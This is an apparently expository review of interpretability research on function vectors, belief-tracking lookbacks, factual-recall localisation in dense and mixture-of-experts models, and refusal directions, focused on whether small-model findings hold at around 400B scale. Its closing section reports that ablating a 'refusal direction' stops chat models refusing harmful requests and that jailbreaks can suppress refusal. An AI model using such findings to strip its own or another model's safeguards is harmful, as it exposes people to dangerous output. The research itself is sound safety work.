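These figures cover only the questions that the model gets right with ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. It recovers the most in the 70B model. But GPT-NeoX does no better than GPT-J, which has less than a third as many parameters, so these three models are weak evidence that recovery increases with size.

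The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. After a phrase of the form "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced an antonym 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

The vector must trigger a computation in later layers that depends on the word. It can't be the difference between a word and its opposite, because if adding $v$ turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", $2v$ would have to be zero. In the same experiments, the effect drops sharply when the vector is added in the late layers, which fits this explanation.

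### Function-vector heads and induction heads

An older explanation is that in-context learning comes from *induction heads*. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. For example, if a text mentions "Ms Okafor", an induction head at a later "Ms" raises the probability of "Okafor".

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both criteria and took the top 2% on each. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores are correlated, and in most models function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and vice versa.

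Because of this correlation, an experiment that disables the top induction heads will also disable some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled the top heads of one type while sparing the top 2% of the other, replacing each disabled head's output with its average. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads in this way lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered it greatly, and the gap between the two types grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types mattered about equally.

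The trend suggests that function-vector heads would also matter in a 400B-class model, but Llama-3.1-405B is nearly 60 times the size of the largest model in the study. The trend is also a reason for caution, because studying only the smallest model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt count the trend as evidence against strong versions of universality, the idea that different models learn the same mechanisms.

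The answer also depends on what one means by in-context learning. Earlier work on induction heads measured it as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrinks with scale. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads during training, but found no induction heads that began as function-vector heads.

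### How reliable are function vectors up to 70B?

Function vectors work less consistently than the first results suggested. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested them on 11 tasks and up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's accuracy with the vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples. With settings close to the original ones, the vector recovered at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. A wide search over the number of heads, the strength and the layer raised this to 52%, but about a quarter of the combinations still recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy.

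The study found almost no pattern in which models responded. The best layer varied widely, and producing an effect sometimes took far more than 2% of the heads. For country capitals in a 7B Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's total. In that case, it is hard to argue that a small set of heads is responsible for the task.

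Summing only the heads with the largest positive effect may also give an incomplete account, because it leaves out heads that suppress the answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates these from the heads that support the answer by changing the rule that the examples demonstrate and testing each head.

A more basic question is whether the vector represents "antonym" at all. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other prompt templates with different prefixes and separators. The vectors still worked in GPT-J, with an average accuracy of 40.0% when the prompt contained no examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested larger changes. It expressed seven concepts as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. The models were Llama-3.1 at 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 at 7B and 72B.

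Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means identical directions). So the format of the question affected the vector more than the concept did.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs do track the concept. For each head, they computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then checked whether the outputs were more similar when the two prompts shared a concept, regardless of format. The sum of the best heads' outputs is a *concept vector*. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 20 heads by this measure and the top 20 by causal effect had no heads in common, and the top 100 lists shared six.

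They then gave the 70B model prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation. Without an added vector, the model favoured the French translation of "salty" and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table lists the tokens that gained the most probability, in percentage points, from adding an antonym vector.

| Prompts that the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
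|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (from *sucré* and *doux*) | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

A function vector from multiple-choice prompts makes the model start a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector is more consistent, but it generally has a smaller effect, and almost none when the prompt has no examples of the concept. The pull towards French was substantial in the 70B and 72B models but negligible in the 7B and 8B ones, so testing only small models would have missed it.

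### The missing test at 400B

No one seems to have published a test of function vectors on a 400B-class model, though one could easily be in the appendix of a paper about something else. Newer studies still use small models. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), for instance, extracts a separate function vector for each prompt in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The computation required is probably part of the reason, since ranking the heads requires patching each one separately. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 100 prompts for each of 37 tasks, which would naively take about 60 million patched runs on Llama-3.1-405B. A researcher could use far fewer prompts, but would also have to search over strengths, layers and numbers of heads, because Da Silva and colleagues' results suggest that a failure at the default settings would mean little.

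A simpler version of the experiment would use *task vectors*, which don't require the ranking. A task vector is the whole residual stream at the last token of a prompt with examples, and the researcher pastes it into a prompt without them. The researcher only has to search over layers. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested with 13 billion or more parameters. The vectors worked less well in models with further training after pretraining, such as chat models, so the base version of Llama-3.1-405B would be the better place to start. A positive result would show that the model encodes a task in one vector, but not which heads produce it.

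### What Carla believes about the cup

Work on belief tracking has got further. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025; later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) studies how models keep track of what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The instructions say that characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, so if the question were what Carla believes the bottle contains, the correct answer would be "unknown".

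According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first marks each important word with an *ordering ID*, which encodes whether the word is the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character and Carla the second. The bottle and the cup are the first and second objects, and beer and coffee are the first and second drinks.

The model then uses these IDs in two lookups. Each one involves three pieces of information:

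- The *payload* is the information to retrieve.
- The *address* is a label stored next to the payload, at the same token.
- The *pointer* is a matching label at a later token, where the model needs the payload.

In the first lookup, the *binding lookback*, the address at the word "coffee" is "second character, second object", and the payload is "second drink". The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the final token receives the pointer "second character, second object". Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies "second drink" to the final token.

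The second lookup, the *answer lookback*, uses that result as its pointer. The word "coffee" also has the address "second drink", and this time the payload is the word itself. Attention brings "coffee" to the final token, and the model outputs it.

The matching uses the ordinary arithmetic of attention. A head computes a query vector $q_t$ from the residual stream at the later token $t$ and a key vector $k_s$ from the stream at each earlier token $s$. The weight it gives to token $s$ is

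$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. The pointer contributes to the query and the address to the key. They don't have to be identical, as long as the head's query and key matrices turn them into vectors with a large dot product.

The two-step arrangement is useful because the model processes the story before it reaches the question. The labels on each drink let it find whichever one the question asks about.

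### Beer, tea or coffee

Prakash and colleagues tested this account with activation patching between pairs of stories. In the original story of one pair, from their slides for *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second. In the other story, Carla first fills a cup with tea, and then Bob fills a bottle with water. Both stories end with the question of what Carla believes the cup contains. The correct answer is coffee for the original story and tea for the other.

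The experimenters copy the residual stream at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. The result should depend on how far the lookup has got at that layer:

| What the copied activations encode | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Neither the answer pointer nor the payload | Coffee |
| The answer pointer, "first drink" | Beer |
| The payload, "tea" | Tea |

Beer is the most informative outcome because it isn't the correct answer to either question and the tea story doesn't mention it. The model can only produce it by following a reference to the first drink and finding beer there. A reference to "Carla's cup" would have led to coffee.

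In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying the activations at layers 34–52 consistently made the model output "beer", while copying them after layer 56 made it output "tea" in all 80 cases. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the answer lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

Other patches locate the earlier steps. One uses a second story with the same characters, objects and drinks, but with its two sentences in the opposite order. Replacing the activations at each drink with those for the same drink in the reordered story changes the drink's ordering ID but not the word. At layers 33–38, this flips the answer from coffee to beer. Another patch swaps the ordering IDs at the characters and objects. This flips the answer at layers 20–34, but only if the activations at the drinks are held fixed. Otherwise, the address and the pointer both change and still match, so the answer stays the same, as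 the account predicts.

The table gives the layers as shares of the 70B model's 80 layers. The last column applies the same shares to a model with 126 layers, such as Llama-3.1-405B, so its values are calculated rather than measured.

| Step | Layers in Llama-3-70B | Relative depth | Same depth in 126 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs at characters and objects | 20–34 | 25–43% | 32–54 |
| Address and payload at the drinks | 33–38 | 41–48% | 52–60 |
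| Answer pointer at the final token | 34–52 | 43–65% | 54–82 |
| Answer payload at the final token | after 56 | from 70% | after 88 |

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookup for stories that say one character can see what the other does. The model marks the sentence about visibility with a *visibility ID*, they suggest, and looks it up when it processes the question. To test this, they copied activations from a story in which the character can see into one in which the character can't, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. In the 70B model, patching the visibility sentence worked at layers 10–23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone but the two worked together, as expected if the pointer and address have to match. Early evidence suggests that the lookup retrieves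 the ordering ID of the character being watched, but this is less certain.

### The repeat on Llama-3.1-405B

Prakash and colleagues ran all the patching experiments from the main part of their paper again on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, through NDIF, with the same sets of paired stories and 80 samples per experiment. They report that the 405B model uses the same mechanism as the 70B one, including the visibility lookup. They ran the model in INT8, so the effects evidently survive at that precision. They also repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with the same result.

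This is a direct test in the strict sense, and a demanding one, because the account makes several separate predictions about the model's output, including the odd answer "beer" and the case in which nothing should change. Eighty samples are enough to detect effects this large, since the standard error of an accuracy is at most about 6 percentage points. The compute required was also manageable, because the experiment patches a few positions in the residual stream rather than every head. Even at all 126 layers, one kind of patch on 80 samples takes only about 10,000 runs.

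The paper presents the 405B results as curves and doesn't state in words which layers each step happens in. It concludes that the steps are the same but doesn't claim that they occur at the same relative depth.

Prakash and colleagues first described the full mechanism in a 70B model, so it would be misleading to call this a small-model finding that survived scaling. It does build on earlier work in smaller models on how models bind things together, such as a box and its contents. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found labels they called binding IDs, and Davies and colleagues (2023) located components that bind variables in Llama-13B. According to Prakash and colleagues' project page, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found ordering IDs in a small part of the activation space and could change which object a model placed in which box by editing activations there. The 405B result supports the idea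 of ordering IDs, but it doesn't repeat any of those experiments.

### What whole-vector patching leaves open

For lack of computing power, Prakash and colleagues left out one part of the 70B study when they moved to the 405B model. In the 70B model, they also patched only a *subspace*, a limited set of directions in the residual stream. To find it, they collected activations from 500 samples, computed the main directions of variation and trained a mask to select the ones that matter. If $W$ is the projection onto the selected directions, the patched activation is

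$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_c + (I - W)\, h_o$$

where $h_o$ comes from the original story and $h_c$ from the other one. Only the part of the activation inside the subspace changes. If $W$ is the identity matrix $I$, the formula reduces to copying the whole vector, which is all they did at 405B.

In the 70B model, patching the subspace at the final token had the same effect as patching the whole vector, so a small part of the activation is enough to carry the pointer. Nobody has shown this for the 405B model, whose activations at those tokens contain the pointer but could spread it over many more directions. The 70B study also used the subspaces to identify attention heads that read the pointer, so the corresponding heads in the 405B model are unknown too.

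The subspaces don't carry over even between datasets in the 70B model, so we can't assume they carry over to larger models. Prakash and colleagues ran some of their tests on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. The answer pointer acted at layers 33–51 and the payload after layer 59, much as in the restaurant stories, but the directions that encoded the pointer were significantly different.

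The BigToM tests also help show whether the model uses an item's order or its position in the text. The restaurant stories follow a template, so the first drink always appears at roughly the same place, and patching between them can't easily distinguish "first drink" from "the drink near this position". The BigToM patches used pairs of unrelated stories, so a fixed position is a much less likely explanation. Prakash and colleagues report these tests only for the 70B model.

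The 405B experiments used stories with two characters, so an ordering ID had only two possible values, and the experiments can't show whether the mechanism extends to a third character. The 405B model answered questions about three characters correctly when none could see the others, but Prakash and colleagues ran the patching experiments for that case only on the 14B Qwen model, where the mechanism held. When the three-character stories included statements about who could see whom, none of the three models solved them consistently. The patching experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they don't explain these failures.

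All three models are dense. DeepSeek-V3's experts replace only its MLP blocks, which might leave a mechanism based on attention largely intact. But its multi-head latent attention computes queries and keys differently, and matching queries with keys is the central step of a lookback. The same pairs of stories would work as a test for lookbacks in DeepSeek-V3.

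## Is factual recall still localized when a model is very large or built from experts?

No one seems to have published a test of where Llama-3.1-405B or DeepSeek-V3 retrieves a fact. The best-known experiments stopped at 20 billion parameters, and the largest model in later work on the question seems to have 106 billion. The original claim was that MLP blocks in a band of middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's name. Later work on small models has mostly supported the claim that retrieval happens at the subject's name, but the claim that it happens in middle-layer MLP blocks now looks too simple.

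### Three runs of the same sentence

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The rest of the sentence is intact, but the model has lost track of which building it is about, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
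3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts one activation back to its clean value and lets the later layers continue from there.

The *indirect effect* of that activation is the probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, assigned the correct answer an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the run corrupted with noise. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP blocks, centred on layer 17 of 48, at the last token of the subject raised the probability to 15.0%. This indirect effect of 6.5 percentage points is about a third of what the noise had removed. Restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered at most 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model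 is about to produce the answer.

The effect at the end of the subject was surprising because, at "Needle", the model hasn't yet processed "is in downtown", the words that determine which fact it must recall. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP blocks add many learned properties of the subject to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the information to the end of the prompt. They found a similar pattern in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though attention in the first layers seemed to matter more in those models.

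Even these results didn't point to one layer, since restoring a single MLP block had almost no effect. That is why the experiment restored ten. The best group of blocks also varied from fact to fact. Choosing it separately for each fact raised the average probability to 23.6%, though picking the best of many noisy results would produce some of that gain anyway.

### Editing works almost anywhere

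Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing one MLP block. Their method, ROME, treats the block's output matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$ (the subject) into a value $v$ (its properties). To move the Space Needle to Paris, it computes a new value $v_*$ for the Space Needle's key $k_*$ and updates the matrix:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

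The matrix $C$ summarises which keys usually occur, and $\Lambda$ is a vector that makes the second equation true. If $C$ is the identity matrix and the keys for the Space Needle and the Colosseum are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the edit changes only the first column of $W$, so the output for the Colosseum's key stays the same. These edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in the blocks that tracing had identified.

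Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest, but the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

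Tracing had little variation to predict, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But tracing also predicted little when edits were less reliable. Across five editing problems, including erasing a fact, and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

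Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still think tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, though that needn't be the best place to intervene. They caution that their conclusions may not extend to models larger than GPT-J. Successfully editing a fact at a middle layer of Llama-3.1-405B would be very weak evidence that the model had stored the fact there.

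### Early MLP blocks or early attention?

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP blocks at the last subject token had the largest effect. In several Qwen2.5 models, early attention also had a large effect, and in some the effect was larger than that of the MLP blocks.

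A second test, called *severing*, gave a different result. The experimenter restores a clean activation but holds a later attention or MLP output at its corrupted value, then measures how much of the recovery disappears. The table shows how much recovery was lost when Choe and colleagues severed the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Loss from severing attention | Loss from severing MLP |
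|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, MLP blocks contribute most to recall in all four models, and attention contributes least in the two Qwen-based ones. In a third test, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions still related to the subject. Removing early attention substantially reduced that count in the Qwen models. The researchers trust this test more because information can flow around a single severed attention layer.

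Another explanation seems at least as likely to me. Early attention may combine the parts of a name at its last token, and the MLP blocks may then retrieve the facts stored about that name. Restoring attention would help because it gives the MLP blocks the right input, and severing the MLP blocks would still stop the retrieval. The results don't settle this, and Llama-3.2-3B behaved more like a Qwen model in the third test, so model family isn't a reliable guide either.

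The DeepSeek models in this comparison are small distilled versions of R1, and they generally behaved like the Qwen and Llama models they were built on.

The position in the sentence where a model recalls a fact seems to vary less across models than the type of component involved. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) traced facts in the language models inside three image-and-text systems and found the same two sites in all three: the early layers at the subject's tokens, where both MLP and attention were involved, and the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt.

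### Several routes to the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) argues that assigning a fact to particular MLP layers is misleading. The researchers looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can answer, using 2,000 facts each for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, the researchers first found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the activations for "Angela Merkel", copy them into every later layer, and still get "German". They then tried to skip layers before that point. They fed the output of each chosen layer directly into the next chosen one, and gave the layers in between activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English",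 the skipped layers were unnecessary. Finally, they repeated the search but let the chosen layers extend past that point, to see whether a different set could also produce "German".

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average steps in the main path, including the input vector | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
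| Facts with a different second path | 80% | 83% |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts needed several layers, which is strong evidence that retrieval is distributed. Whether retrieval is non-contiguous is less clear in Llama, where two-thirds of the main paths skipped no layers. The second paths show that other layers can compute the answer when an experimenter forces the information through them, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these paths in an ordinary run. However, their greedy search would miss many possible paths, so it probably underestimates the redundancy.

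This could also explain the editing results. If recalling a fact takes several processing steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, even if the information comes from elsewhere.

Factual recall is also distributed across components at the end of the prompt. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied mainly Pythia-2.8B and found separate groups of components whose contributions add up. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads use the subject and promote "Italy" and "Rome", while others use the word "country" and promote "Italy" and "Spain". If each group adds 2 points to the score of each of its words, "Italy" gets 4 and the others get 2, so the model answers correctly even though neither group could have picked "Italy" alone.

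### Why removing a component may change little

Researchers often test a component by *ablating* it, which means replacing its output with zeros, an average or a value from another prompt. The answer may stay the same even if the component was involved, because later layers can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed this for factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. In one example, layer 20 compensated for part of the effect of removing layer 18.

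Suppose layer 18 normally adds 3 points to the score for the right answer and layer 20 adds 1. If layer 20 adds 3 points after layer 18 is removed, the total falls by only 1 point, even though layer 18 normally contributes three-quarters of it. This compensation is called *self-repair*. Late MLP blocks can have a similar effect, because they normally reduce the leading answer's score and reduce it less when that score is lower.

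In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads and found self-repair on ordinary training text in several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. They identified two contributing mechanisms but doubted that there was a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think there is one. In their account, nothing switches on after the removal. Some components oppose the main signal all the time, and removing the signal also removes the opposition. They describe a component's contribution to the answer as

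$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the main signal (1 in a normal run, 0 when it is gone). With own = 1 and $\gamma = -2$, the component contributes −1 in a normal run and +1 after the removal, so it appears to have come to the rescue. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 components they examined had a reliable slope $\gamma$, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The task was to judge statements true or false, not to complete them, and they had chosen components linked to words for truth and falsity. The account may therefore cover only some of the self-repair in factual recall.

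Under either explanation, an MLP block in a larger model such as Llama-3.1-405B may contribute heavily to the model's answers in a normal run, even if removing it barely affects them. An experimenter can check by measuring what the block and the later layers contribute before and after the removal.

### Tracing a fact through a router

If an experimenter restores the MLP output of a mixture-of-experts layer and the model's answer recovers, any of the experts the router picked could have caused the recovery. The noise in the corrupted run can also make the router pick different experts.

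Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, deal with this by keeping each run's routing fixed. They measure an expert's contribution $c_e$ by subtracting the block's output without that expert from its full output. They then calculate how the contribution differs between the clean and noised runs:

$$c_e(x) = \mathrm{MoE}(x) - \mathrm{MoE}_{\setminus e}(x), \qquad \delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{noised}})$$

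They add $\delta_e$, the expert's contribution in the clean run minus its contribution in the noised run, to the block's output in the noised run. If an expert contributes $(2, 1)$ in the clean run and $(0.5, 1)$ in the noised run, $\delta_e$ is $(1.5, 0)$. If the router doesn't pick the expert in the noised run, its contribution there is zero and $\delta_e$ is $(2, 1)$. When they subtract an expert, no other expert replaces it.

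The outcome is the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right answer and for a chosen wrong one, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33. An expert's *rescue* is how much its patch widens this gap in favour of the right answer. Its *specificity* is its rescue minus that of other experts the router picked in the same layer.

Lu and colleagues tested two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion per token, and routes each token to 8 of 128 experts in each layer. Mixtral-8x7B has about 47 billion parameters, uses about 13 billion per token, and routes each token to 2 of 8 experts in each layer. For each model, they chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts, then tested that choice on another 128.

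In Qwen3, expert 69 in layer 44 had a specificity of +0.459 compared with the active expert whose router weight was closest. Part of this advantage came from the size of its patch, since a longer vector tends to have a larger effect. With both patches scaled to the same length, the specificity fell to +0.188 (95% confidence interval 0.119 to 0.259). A patch taken from a different fact didn't help (−0.032), so the expert's contribution was specific to the fact. But the expert accounted for only about half of the layer's rescue, and it never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

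In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active expert, with a specificity of −0.062 at equal length. The pair the router picked beat randomly chosen pairs by 0.303. So the recovery depended on the pair the router picked, and the selected expert had no special role within it. The two models differ in too many ways to say whether the number of experts explains this.

All these patches were at the last token of the prompt, and layer 44 is near the end of Qwen3's 48 layers. The experiment therefore tests the late site, where the model is about to answer, and not whether experts look up the fact earlier, at the end of the subject's name.

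### Switching off twenty experts

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B the same factual questions in 12 to 42 languages. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them per token. Both models often answered a question correctly in some languages but not in others. For each question, the method selects experts that the router weighted more heavily when the answer was right, and excludes those that were prominent across many questions.

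They then stopped the router from picking the selected experts, so other experts took their place, and asked the questions again. The table shows how often a previously correct answer became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those selected for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those selected for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

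On average this took only 20 of GLM-4.5-Air's 5,760 routed experts, and 17 of Qwen3's 6,144. The middle row is the most important control because it shows that the selected experts mattered for particular questions, not just for answering questions in general. The selected experts were scattered across many layers, though, so the small number of experts doesn't mean that recall happens in a single location.

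The test also leaves out the facts a model knows best, because it needs wrong answers for comparison. Switching off experts was markedly less effective when the model had been right in more than 80% of languages. It even corrected some wrong answers, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as a sign that the model can reach an answer through other experts. They also note that a model may need an expert to retrieve a fact even if that expert doesn't store it.

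An expert may be the wrong unit for locating facts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined six mixture-of-experts models with up to 35 billion parameters. They found that the neurons most active for a domain, such as medicine or code, were spread over experts that also served other domains. They studied domains rather than single facts, but the neurons involved in recalling a single fact could be spread out in the same way.

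### Predictions for Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3

If findings from smaller models hold for Llama-3.1-405B, restoring a group of early or middle MLP blocks at the last subject token should recover part of the answer, and restoring any one block should do little. The group would probably have to be larger than in the original experiment, since ten of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers correspond proportionally to about 26 of the 405B model's 126.

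It is harder to predict which layers will matter most in the 405B model. The strongest group of layers in GPT-2 XL was centred about 35% of the way through the model, while the main path in Llama-3.1-8B ended about 15% of the way through. In the 405B model, those positions would be around layers 45 and 18. The two experiments measure different things, but the gap is wide enough that a researcher should test every layer. With 100 facts, that takes about 12,600 restored runs for each type of component. The researcher would also need to adjust the noise, as was done for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

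DeepSeek-V3 has many small experts, so it resembles Qwen3-30B-A3B more than Mixtral. If many small experts lead to narrower roles, some of V3's experts should show positive specificity at the end of the prompt. Switching off the same share of experts as in GLM-4.5-Air would mean switching off about 50 of V3's 14,848. I expect this would break many of the less familiar facts and few of the well-known ones. The router can't switch off V3's shared experts, so a trace should measure their contribution separately.

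## Is refusal still carried by one direction in the largest models?

Expert routing complicates experiments on refusal, as it does experiments on factual recall. The claim from small models is that a chat model refuses a harmful request when one particular direction is strong enough in its residual stream. The largest model in published tests of this claim seems to have 72 billion parameters, and the largest mixture-of-experts model about 47 billion. Even at those sizes, refusal seems to involve several directions that share a component.

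### Necessary, sufficient, or the only one?

Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. They hypothesized that the resulting direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. In tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all of them dense, they reported that removing the direction reduced refusal of harmful requests and adding it caused refusal of harmless ones.

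Testing whether the direction is necessary for refusal and whether it is sufficient takes separate experiments. If it is necessary, removing it from the model's activations should stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The experiment should also check that the model otherwise behaves as before, since a model damaged enough to output nonsense would also stop refusing. If the direction is sufficient, adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, while adding a random vector of the same length should not.

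Removing the refusal direction leaves a model's other behaviour only roughly unchanged. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that removing the mean-difference direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in all seven models they checked. In Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell from 70.8 to 63.3. Removing a refusal direction that they found by optimisation lowered it less, to 67.9, so the mean difference probably includes something besides refusal.

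Even a direction that passes both tests may not be the only one involved in refusal. Suppose a model refuses in two steps, first representing the request as harmful and then producing the refusal, with a direction for each. Removing either direction would stop the refusal, and adding either could start one. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found something similar. Harmfulness and refusal had separate directions, and a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal) had suppressed the refusal. Subtracting a model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones could easily mix the two directions.

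### Cones and kinds of refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for more refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They found *cones* of up to five dimensions in every model. A five-dimensional cone has five perpendicular directions, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. The number of dimensions has no sharp cutoff, because the weakest mixtures worked less well as it grew.

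Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a second, perpendicular one became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, under which removing either direction must not change the strength of the other at any layer. Several directions met this standard, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are. However, each additional direction had less effect on refusal.

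Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed to support higher-dimensional cones, possibly because their residual streams are wider. The width grows from 1,536 in the 1.5B model to 5,120 in the 14B model. If width is the reason, Llama-3.1-405B, with a width of 16,384, might have many more refusal directions, while DeepSeek-V3, at 7,168, might have only slightly more than the 14B model. But these are extrapolations from one family of small models.

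A model can also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals for safety reasons, such as hate speech, and refusals of requests that were incomplete or treated the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

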